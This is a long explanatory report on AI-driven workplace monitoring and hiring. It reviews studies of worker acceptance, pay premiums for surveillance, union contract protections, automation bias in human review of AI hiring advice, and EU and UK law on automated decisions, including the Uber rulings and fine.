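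Respondents were also judging someone else's hypothetical job, and fewer than half of them had jobs themselves. Nikolova found much the same results when she left out everyone over 66, and she found no clear difference between people with and without jobs. Still, none of them had worked under the system. Doing so might change their views, for example if it spotted a faulty machine or spent a week telling them to rest.

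### Extra pay for being watched

If AI monitoring makes a job worse, workers might want more money to do it. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. Suppose two warehouses offer the same work, but one tracks its workers' every movement. A worker who would take the untracked job for $20 an hour, but the tracked one only for $22 or more, needs a differential of $2 an hour. If enough people share her preference, the warehouse that tracks workers must pay more to fill its jobs, as long as applicants know about the tracking and can work elsewhere.

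The Dutch respondents gave no consistent sign of wanting such a premium. They named about the same appropriate monthly salary for the worker whether humans or AI did the monitoring. The margin of error rules out an average premium for AI-only monitoring of more than about €15 a month, or half a percent of the roughly €2,800 they considered fair. The estimated premium for the mixed system was slightly negative. Nikolova finds this difficult to explain. She suggests that people may think of wages as payment for productivity, or may judge fair pay separately from whether a job is pleasant.

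The question may also be a poor way to find a compensating differential, because respondents judged what salary was appropriate for a factory worker, not the lowest salary at which they would do the job themselves. The answer bands were €500 wide, so anyone who thought the monitoring deserved an extra €50 a month usually could not say so.

Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, found that people wanted substantially higher pay to accept a job with surveillance. The study showed 2,614 current and former clients of an employment centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts, up to nine pairs of jobs each and asked which job in each pair they would take. The jobs varied at random in their wage, which was usually close to the participant's own, and in five other features, including whether the workplace had a union and how closely the employer watched people.

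In every job, the employer tracked the quality of people's work and their weekly productivity. In half of the jobs, it also used audio, video, GPS and software to monitor when, where and how people worked, including their conversations with colleagues. The descriptions didn't say whether software or a manager would act on the data, so this is surveillance rather than automated decision-making.

To put a price on each feature, Lewis estimated how much the feature changed people's choices and divided that by the effect of a change in wages:

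willingness to pay = *b* / *g*

Here *b* is how much a feature changes the chance that someone chooses a job, and *g* is how much that chance changes per unit of log wage. Small differences in log wage are close to proportional changes in pay. For example, if surveillance lowered the chance by 24 points and a 10% pay rise increased it by 15 points, surveillance would be about as bad as a 16% pay cut. The next table gives the actual estimates, with dollar figures based on the sample's median wage of $26 an hour and a 40-hour week.

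| Feature | Value as a share of wages | Value per week |
|---|---|---|
| Close digital surveillance | −16% | −$166 |
| Option to work remotely | +13% | +$135 |
| Employee resource group | +5% | +$52 |
| Human resources department that seeks feedback | +4% | +$42 |
| Union | +3% | +$31 |

In this experiment, an employee resource group is a group run by management in which employees and managers share ideas for improving the workplace. Lewis had already deducted union dues from the wage, so the value of the union is what people would pay on top of those dues.

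These choices were hypothetical, but most participants seem to have taken them seriously. When two jobs differed only in their wages, 85% picked the better-paid one. People whose real jobs had a feature also tended to value it more than others did, except when the feature was a feedback-seeking department. The sample is the bigger problem. The employment centre emailed nearly 85,000 people, but only about 3% took part, and they were older, more often women and much better educated than the centre's usual clients.

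Opinions also varied widely. If preferences follow a normal curve, as one of Lewis's models assumes, about one person in six would need no extra pay to accept close surveillance. Participants under 40 priced it at 12% of wages, and those over 40 at 18%. Managers disliked the idea of being watched even more than other employees.

This variation makes actual wages a poor guide to what most workers think. An employer with only a few closely monitored jobs could fill them with people who don't mind, and would then have little need to pay a premium. Employees may also not know they are monitored, in which case they wouldn't ask for higher pay to make up for it. Only 9% of Lewis's participants believed that software tracked their devices at work, far below the rates in most other surveys.

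The Dutch and American results may conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different comparisons. Lewis compared intrusive surveillance with ordinary weekly tracking, which gave workers much more privacy. In the Dutch factory, the worker was monitored continuously in every version, and only who or what did the monitoring changed.

### Does having a say make up for surveillance?

A union did not make surveillance more tolerable to the people in Holyoke, who valued one about equally in jobs with and without close surveillance. Given the margin of error, a union could have offset some of the 16% penalty for surveillance, but less than 2 percentage points. The human resources department that sought feedback may have reduced the penalty by about 1.4 points, but a second statistical model did not confirm this. All three forms of voice together were worth about 12% of wages, too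 little to make up for the surveillance.

These results do not show that workers think unions are useless against monitoring. The job descriptions said that the workplace had a union and that the employer recorded employees' conversations, so participants could reasonably infer that the union had either failed to prevent the surveillance or agreed to it. Lewis did not offer participants a job in which a union had negotiated limits on what the employer could record, which is the kind of protection unions say they want to win.

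Participants in the experiment did not seem to see employers' own forms of consultation as a substitute for a union. On average, they valued the resource group and the feedback-seeking department slightly more than the union, but having either one did not noticeably reduce the value they placed on a union. The averages include managers, who would have paid about 3% of wages to avoid a union. Other employees valued a union at about 4% of wages, almost as much as the two alternatives.

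### Consultation before the software arrives

Employees may benefit more from having a say before their employer has settled on a system. Anna Milanez tested this in *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper on a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and representatives of the works council (a body employees elect to represent them within a firm) discussed how a simulated algorithmic management system should operate. Its settings affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. The participants agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

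This is encouraging, but the finding is only that participants agreed on a design. The law professors Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) go further in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, saying that consultation in the experiment preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. Nobody has yet shown that the agreed design would do either on a factory floor. The setting was also favourable, because all three firms had works councils and their managers were used to negotiating with employees. Milanez calls for tests with more people and in other sectors and countries.

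Aloisi and De Stefano mainly argue that consultation isn't enough. Employees who hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it have no real influence, because the employer has usually already chosen the product and signed the contract. An employer can also listen to employees and change nothing. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover the design of a system as well as its introduction. They also want rights to independent human review and a duty on employers to suspend harmful systems.

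Consultation doesn't require a union, so it can happen where bargaining isn't possible. Employees who do the work may also spot problems that neither managers nor union negotiators would think of. For example, a warehouse picker may know that one aisle is always blocked on Monday mornings, and software that doesn't account for this will record her as slow.

### What union contracts provide

Some American unions have already negotiated rules on algorithmic management. Hertel-Fernandez and the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025 for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). They asked members whether their contracts required employers to do any of six things, such as notify workers about new monitoring tools or let them correct the data.

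About 38% reported at least one such term, and 42% didn't know. So about two thirds of those who could answer had some protection, though most of them reported only one or two terms. The most common was notification, at 23%. Between 12% and 18% reported a right to dispute decisions made with the data, which is the closest term to an appeal.

Members whose contracts had these terms were more likely to say they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs and had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. Hertel-Fernandez cautions that this doesn't prove the contracts were responsible. A member who goes to meetings and reads her contract will know more about its terms and may feel more influential for other reasons. Contracts were about 7 percentage points more likely to include such terms where the union had prepared to strike, and the same was true where it had invited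 members to bargaining sessions. Members of such unions may well feel more powerful regardless of what the contract says about software.

A right to dispute decisions was associated with a better understanding of the tools, but not with a greater sense of influence over technology. Notification, explanations, and rights to see and correct the data were associated with a greater sense of influence. This difference may arise because a worker can win her own dispute without changing the system that caused it. These are correlations within one survey, so they hint at differences between contract terms but don't establish a ranking.

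About a quarter of the members said they understood how the tools affected their jobs but had no meaningful input into technology at work. Overall, 38% agreed that they had such input and 34% disagreed. "Strongly disagree" was the most common single answer.

Among members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one term covering these tools, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Hertel-Fernandez had expected the opposite, since the tools have spread. Members have had longer to learn about older contracts, but he doubts that this explains the whole pattern. The protections also weren't concentrated in the sectors where monitoring is most common. Members in retail and manufacturing were among the least likely to report them.

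### Four remedies for an impossible target

The available remedies apply at different stages. For example, warehouse software might set a target that most pickers can meet only by skipping their breaks, and warn everyone who falls short.

| Remedy | What it could do about the target | Evidence on how people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | Excuse a picker whom the supervisor believes | No better than AI alone in the Dutch factory vignette |
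| Individual appeal | Cancel one picker's warning | Members with a right to dispute decisions report more understanding, but no more influence |
| Consultation before introduction | Lower the target before the software goes live, if the employer agrees | Agreement on a design in three German firms |
| Collective bargaining | Forbid warnings based on the target, in a contract the union can enforce | Members with contract terms on monitoring report more understanding and more input |

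No study has directly compared supervisors, appeals, consultation and bargaining, and the evidence in the last column is too mixed to rank them. They differ more clearly in what they can change. If a target is unreasonable for everyone, a supervisor or an appeal can only grant exceptions to individual pickers, which leaves the target in place for the next shift. Consultation and bargaining can change the target itself.

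Bargaining also doesn't remove the need for appeals, because no contract can anticipate every mistake in one person's record, like the Amazon worker's hour that the system logged as a break. An employee in that position needs a manager who will correct the mistake, and a system that is well designed in general is of little use to her. The contract should therefore include a right to appeal.

Many workers can't use the collective remedies. Only about 10% of American workers belong to a union. Unions are often stronger in Europe, but Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that many unions "do not actually have the expertise or the capacities" to deal with algorithms at work. Negotiators who can't tell what a scoring system measures may win little more than the right to be told about it.

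### Accepting a system that wears people out

An employee can accept a system that is bad for her. She may think its targets are fair, or that every employer uses something similar, and still come home exhausted. Studies of acceptance will miss this harm unless they also measure health and strain.

*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses a 2024 survey of European employees by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions. It defines job strain as having job demands that exceed the resources a worker has to meet them, such as autonomy and support. Employees under algorithmic management generally reported more strain, and the largest differences in demands were in workload, time pressure and emotional demands. The link with strain was strongest for software that schedules work or monitors performance and weakest for software that allocates tasks.

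Scheduling is the surprising item on that list, because it was among the uses that Europeans minded least in the Eurobarometer. It doesn't look fairly harmless in the data on strain, so people's objections don't seem to track the harm to them. Perhaps poll respondents picture a convenient rota, while employees think of a shift that changes at short notice.

Monitoring had the clearest links with poor well-being. Employees who were already under strain and whose performance was monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement with their work than either condition alone would predict, though Eurofound describes this extra effect as small. Automated task allocation had no such effect. Automated scheduling may have slightly reduced the effects of strain, but that result was only marginally significant.

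These are associations, and some of the causation could run the other way. Employers may be more likely to install monitoring software in jobs that were already fast and closely controlled, such as call-centre work. Following the same employees before and after the software arrives would provide better evidence of its effects than comparing different employees in one year.

How employers use the data probably matters too. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) surveyed American workers and linked monitoring for disciplinary or punitive reasons to worse health. This is one argument for contract terms that restrict how an employer may use monitoring data. Such terms could remove the threat of punishment even where the employer insists on keeping the software.

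## Do human reviewers correct the system's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but they let many through and add their own. Employers rely on them heavily. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation even when it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, describes two forms of this bias. A recruiter makes an error of commission by rejecting a strong applicant because the software scored her low, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the software didn't flag it.

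### Five résumés in four minutes

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist racially biased advice from an AI. The 528 participants were Americans who joined through Prolific, and they were not professional recruiters. In each round, a participant read a job description and five men's résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the AI never recommended him.

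Participants chose without advice in the first round. In the other three rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either copied the bias the researchers had measured in three real language models or reversed it. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Everyone had to choose three people, so one group always got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often White candidates got the extra place for eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

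| Simulated AI | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Under severe bias, participants sided with the AI about 90% of the time for these jobs and about 85% of the time for eight low-paid ones. Participants had to pick one more person than the AI recommended, so a candidate it passed over still had a fair chance of an interview. The published figures imply that this chance fell from about 75% to 55%, while a recommended candidate's rose to 95%.

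The four qualified candidates were so evenly matched that a participant could reasonably use the recommendation to break a tie. So the experiment shows that reviewers pass on a system's bias, but not that they would reject a clearly better candidate on its advice. Ties are probably common in real hiring too, when hundreds of similar people apply. A reviewer looking at five résumés also has little chance of noticing a bias that only shows up over many decisions, so a bias audit should check for it.

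Distrusting the AI gave participants limited protection from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI severely favoured non-White candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant mostly ignored severe bias that matched common stereotypes but followed severe bias that contradicted those stereotypes, perhaps because they recognised only the kind of bias they expected.

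The results probably overstate how well the average reviewer performs. Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, so the analysis covers people who were paying some attention.

### Professionals who overrule good advice

Experienced reviewers may follow software much less, but that doesn't mean they correct its mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The HR professionals chose which of two "applicants" to hire. The applicants had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to.

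Some participants decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the discriminatory AI led them to favour men. When either AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice, but they overruled it so often that they earned no more than participants without AI.

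Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. The professionals had just stated which characteristics they preferred, and the applicants differed on several of them. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study had four similar résumés and little time. No single figure describes how often people follow AI, and a low rate doesn't prove that they are reviewing its recommendations well.

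Human review corrects mistakes only if reviewers can tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding introduced a mistake more than twice as often as it fixed one. Zhao and Wei cite a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues that found the same pattern in real hiring, where managers' exceptions to a job test's recommendations were linked with worse hires.

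### Adding a person can lower accuracy

Letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions can make them more willing to use it but worse at the task. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' maths results, a task Dietvorst and colleagues used in 2018. Participants chose whether to get each set of predictions from an algorithm or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Only some participants could change the predictions before submitting them.

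When participants couldn't change the algorithm's predictions, they chose to use it 66% of the time. The option to adjust predictions raised this share by 7 percentage points, but the average error also rose slightly, from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. Participants often used this option, changing 63% of the predictions.

More worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust the predictions that were furthest from the truth, which are the errors a reviewer most needs to catch. They adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes when they did. A likely explanation is that the algorithm is furthest off when a pupil's result doesn't fit his profile, and participants had only the same profile to go on. A recruiter who rereads a misleading résumé has much the same problem.

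*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) compared people, models, and people working with models. Online workers saw eight short biographies and had to pick the four people in a given occupation, such as the surgeons in a group of physicians. The table averages the published results over six occupations.

| Who chose | Correct candidates found |
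|---|---|
| People alone | 58% |
| Neural network alone | 85% |
| People advised by the neural network | 66% |
| Simpler word-count model alone | 83% |
| People advised by the simpler model | 72% |
| People given random recommendations | 57% |

People did better with a good model than without one, but lost much of its advantage. They did about as well with random advice as with none, so they weren't following advice blindly. Some combinations of person and model showed less gender bias than people alone, and others showed more. An employer therefore can't work out how biased its hiring will be by testing the software and the recruiters separately. These models date from 2019, and people may respond differently to current systems, which can generate arguments for their recommendations.

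### What makes review better

Reviewers seem to do better if they judge a case before they see the software's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants and saw an AI's assessment either before or after making up their minds. Wrong assessments misled them more when they came first. A recruiter could likewise record her own view of each application before seeing the score, though this would use up much of the time the software was meant to save.

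That is harder in an appeal, because the reviewer knows the software rejected the applicant. An employer could mix appeals with applications that passed and not tell reviewers which were which, but none of these experiments tested this.

Warnings may help too. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selecting applicants with an AI's help checked the information more thoroughly if they had read that the system could make errors. Reminding them of their own responsibility didn't have this effect. Wilson and colleagues found that participants made less stereotyped choices, by up to about 13 points, if they first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. But no single comparison was statistically significant, and participants' test scores didn't predict their choices.

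Giving reviewers more information has had disappointing results. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that wrong advice still hurt performance in a personnel selection task when the AI explained itself. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interfaces affected how often people followed correct advice but didn't detectably help them catch the AI's mistakes.

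Authority to overturn the system's decisions is not enough either. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study could ignore the AI without consequences for themselves, but usually didn't. Real recruiters may have less freedom. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance.

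Such feedback is hard to collect in hiring, because employers see how well their recruits do but rarely how well a rejected applicant would have done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of software that scores recorded interviews. It lists two outcomes for this example, the time taken to hire and the later performance of the people hired. Both could look good even if the software regularly rejected good applicants.

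More time per case might help, but Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their experiment can't show how much.

Results from courts are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded to a claim. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, and on most requirements they did at least as well as the assistant alone. Errors are probably easier to spot when reviewers check one requirement at a time than when they check an overall "fit" score.

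*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have been better at identifying which additional details in the case reports mattered. The study covered only 62 judges, but it suggests that a reviewer is most useful when she has information the software lacks.

### Sixty wrongful rejections

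Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 300 are qualified. The software wrongly rejects 60 of the qualified applicants (20%) and correctly rejects all 700 unqualified ones. Reviewers would have to check all 760 rejections to be sure of finding the 60 mistakes. In a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 88% of executives agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly.

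A recruiter who spends two minutes on every rejection needs about 25 hours to review them all. If she overturns 10% of the wrongful ones, she reinstates 6 people, with more than four hours of review for each. If she overturns half, she reinstates 30, with about 50 minutes for each.

Alternatively, the employer could hear appeals. If 10% of rejected applicants appeal and each case takes ten minutes, the 76 appeals take about 13 hours. But if qualified people appeal at the same rate as everyone else, only 6 of the 60 will appeal, so even a perfect reviewer can restore at most 6. Appeals would restore more if qualified people were more likely to appeal, as they might be if the employer told them why it rejected them.

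| Design | Staff time | Qualified people restored | Still wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all rejections, overturn 10% of wrongful ones | 25 hours | 6 | 54 |
| Check all rejections, overturn half of wrongful ones | 25 hours | 30 | 30 |
| Hear 76 appeals, 6 from qualified people, and overturn half of those | 13 hours | 3 | 57 |
| Hear 76 appeals, 24 from qualified people, and overturn half of those | 13 hours | 12 | 48 |

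Reviewers who check every decision still miss qualified people whose files look weak on a quick reading, especially if the reviewers have already seen the score. When they review only appeals, they miss everyone who doesn't ask for a review, which could be a large group if, as Chao and Choi found, people are less inclined to appeal when AI makes the decision.

The table also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Only about 8% of the 760 rejections are wrong. Suppose the recruiter who restores 30 qualified people also restores 5% of the 700 unqualified ones, or 35 people. More than half of her reversals are then mistakes, even though she judges 95% of the unqualified applicants correctly. This is tolerable if the next step is an interview that can screen them out, but it helps explain why overrides can so often make decisions worse.

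The employer could also improve the software. Cutting wrongful rejections from 20% to 10% would mean 30 fewer qualified people rejected, as many as the better of the two recruiters restores, with no review of individual cases. Someone would still have to find out why the software rejects qualified people. A close reading of 100 randomly chosen rejections would include about 8 qualified people. If several of them were rejected under the same rule, such as one requiring a keyword, the employer could change it and rescore everyone, including people who would never have appealed.

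### Respect, accountability and better review

Defenders of human review can argue that it has value as a form of respect even if it corrects few mistakes. Wang and colleagues' finding that an appeal kept its value as errors rose is consistent with this. But the argument works much better for appeals than for routine checks, because an applicant gets no sense of respect from a two-minute check she never hears about. And even if applicants feel respected, the 54 qualified people whom the weaker recruiter leaves rejected still don't get an interview.

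One argument for human review is that someone should be accountable for a decision that affects a person's livelihood. Wilson and colleagues accept this and, despite their results, don't want to remove people from hiring. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight can reduce accountability, because reviewers who can't do what the policy expects make a faulty system look safe and let the agency and the software company avoid blame.

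Kupfer and colleagues found that reminding hiring reviewers of their responsibility didn't make them check more, which gives Green some support. Accountability would mean more if it fell on a manager who could change the software and had to report how many wrongful rejections reviewers found. Green similarly proposes that agencies show their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

A third reply is that bad review is a reason to improve review, not to abandon it. The court studies show that people can add something to a good system, but under conditions that résumé screening often lacks. Rereading the same file more slowly may not be enough. Sele and Chugunova point out that the result depends partly on the reviewer's expertise and the information she can use.

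An appeal could supply that information if the applicant can add to her file. She might explain that her certificate has a different name abroad, or that a two-year gap was parental leave. The reviewer would then have a new reason to disagree with the software. In the hiring experiments here, reviewers worked only from the material they were given and never heard from the applicant, so their poor record is weak evidence of how well that kind of appeal would work.

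## What right to human review does the law give?

Applicants in the European Union and the United Kingdom can usually demand human review if software alone rejected them. EU law requires member states to give platform workers a stronger right, but only four had passed the necessary national laws by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Most American workers have no general right to human review.

### Decisions that software makes alone

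Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Employers may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, so it protects an applicant even if she hasn't objected.

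An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, which is in effect a right to appeal. The employer must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

The contract exception may cover a lot of hiring. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection regulators accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically find suitable candidates unless software first removes the irrelevant ones. Consent is a weaker basis, because an applicant who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

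Winning a review doesn't guarantee a second chance at the job. Employers normally have a month to respond to a request, and Article 22 doesn't oblige them to keep the vacancy open in the meantime.

The legal scholar Adams-Prassl notes that nearly all attempts to regulate these systems centre on banning significant decisions that are fully automated. Article 22, for example, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a manager genuinely takes part in a rejection, the applicant has no right under it to human review. This gives employers a reason to have someone approve every rejection, and the applicant then loses that right unless a court or regulator finds that the approval was a formality.

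### Was the human intervention real?

Under the 2018 guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided what this means in practice when it ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that software only flagged suspicious activity, and that employees on a specialist risk team then examined each case and made the decision. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

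The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than a "purely symbolic" act. Uber had given too little evidence of what the employees had assessed and what qualified them to do it. Having a review team was not enough, and the company had to show what the team had done in the drivers' cases. Placing the burden of proof on the company matters because a driver or an applicant can rarely find out whether anyone read the file.

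In the other two cases, drivers wanted to know how the companies' software treated them. The court found that automated systems for allocating rides could also affect drivers significantly, so the right to information isn't limited to dismissals. It also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrecy allowed them to disclose nothing. These rulings don't bind courts in other countries, but an employer that wants to be able to defend its review process would be wise to keep evidence of it, such as records of which files a recruiter opened and how often she overruled the software.

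Employers can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by buying scores from a vendor. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's hiring score if recruiters almost never depart from it.

### The €825 million fine

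On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", whereas the Amsterdam case was about how thorough the review was. Software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed those whose ratings stayed low.

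The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped these practices and appealed the fine, so there is no final judgment yet.

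Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's global turnover. The legal maximum is 4%. The fine is large enough for other companies to take notice, but it does less for the drivers, who lost their income years earlier and whose complaint reached the French regulator in 2020.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Review before the decision is worth much more than review afterwards to someone who lives on this income, because a driver who wins her appeal after a month has still gone a month without fares.

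### What data protection law can't fix

Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with data protection rules such as the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Dubal's more basic objection is that EU data laws treat workers as autonomous individuals when they are subordinate to the companies they work for. On this view, rights to transparency and consent don't do enough to prevent harm.

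The objection is strongest when the rule itself is at fault, because an individual appeal leaves the rule in place. Discrimination law may be more useful in such cases. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised couriers through a system that gave them less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

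### What the UK changed in February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D.

Previously, a British employer that let software reject applicants on its own had to meet the conditions of one of the three exceptions. Now it can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. For decisions based on sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnicity or trade union membership, the employer still needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a basis in contract or law.

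The reform removed the presumption that a person makes the decision, but it kept the safeguards for individuals. If an employer makes a significant decision about an applicant without meaningful human involvement, it must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Under the ICO's test, the rules on solely automated decisions still apply when a manager approves a list of rejections without reading the files.

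Applicants can use the appeal only if they know about it. The ICO found that employers often don't realise their decisions are solely automated, and those employers have no reason to tell applicants how to contest them.

Further rules may follow. The UK government consulted on workplace monitoring technologies from 8 July to 30 September 2026, but the consultation document, *Make Work Pay* (2026), was not government policy.

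### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system and the people who run it. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance, make decisions about promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

The company that develops such a system must design it so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell employees before using the system at work, and tell applicants that it is using one to make or help make decisions about them.

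None of this gives a rejected applicant a right to a fresh decision. An employer could comply by having a trained person supervise the system, without ever reopening her case. The AI Act does give her a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects her, and of the main elements of that decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers many people whom Article 22 leaves out. An explanation could help her decide whether to sue for discrimination.

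*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Act imposes fewer obligations on employers than on the companies that supply the software. That makes sense for design faults, which employers can't easily fix. But employers control whether reviewers have enough time and whether reviewers get into trouble for disagreeing with the software.

A ban on AI that infers emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk employment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reportedly settled on 2 December 2027. The oversight rules may not protect applicants before then.

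### A stronger right for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to what people tell pollsters they want. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, end her contract or do something equally damaging. The protection also covers self-employed people, which is how platforms classify many of their workers.

For other decisions, the worker can ask for an explanation and then for a review. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, compensate her.

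These rights apply to decisions that an automated system "takes or supports", so the platform can't avoid them by adding a person to the process. A courier doesn't have to prove that the human involvement was symbolic, which the Uber drivers in Amsterdam in effect had to argue. The Directive also protects reviewers from dismissal or discipline for overriding the software. That could help in situations like the Italian and German experiment, where professionals were unwilling to challenge their company's guidelines.

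A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, where no such law applies, gives some idea of how many need human review. Simet and Bacciarelli, who work for the organisation, report that nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That is roughly one respondent in seven, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

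### Four states out of 27

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most EU countries don't have them yet. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). By then, about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three states, without Lithuania, and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

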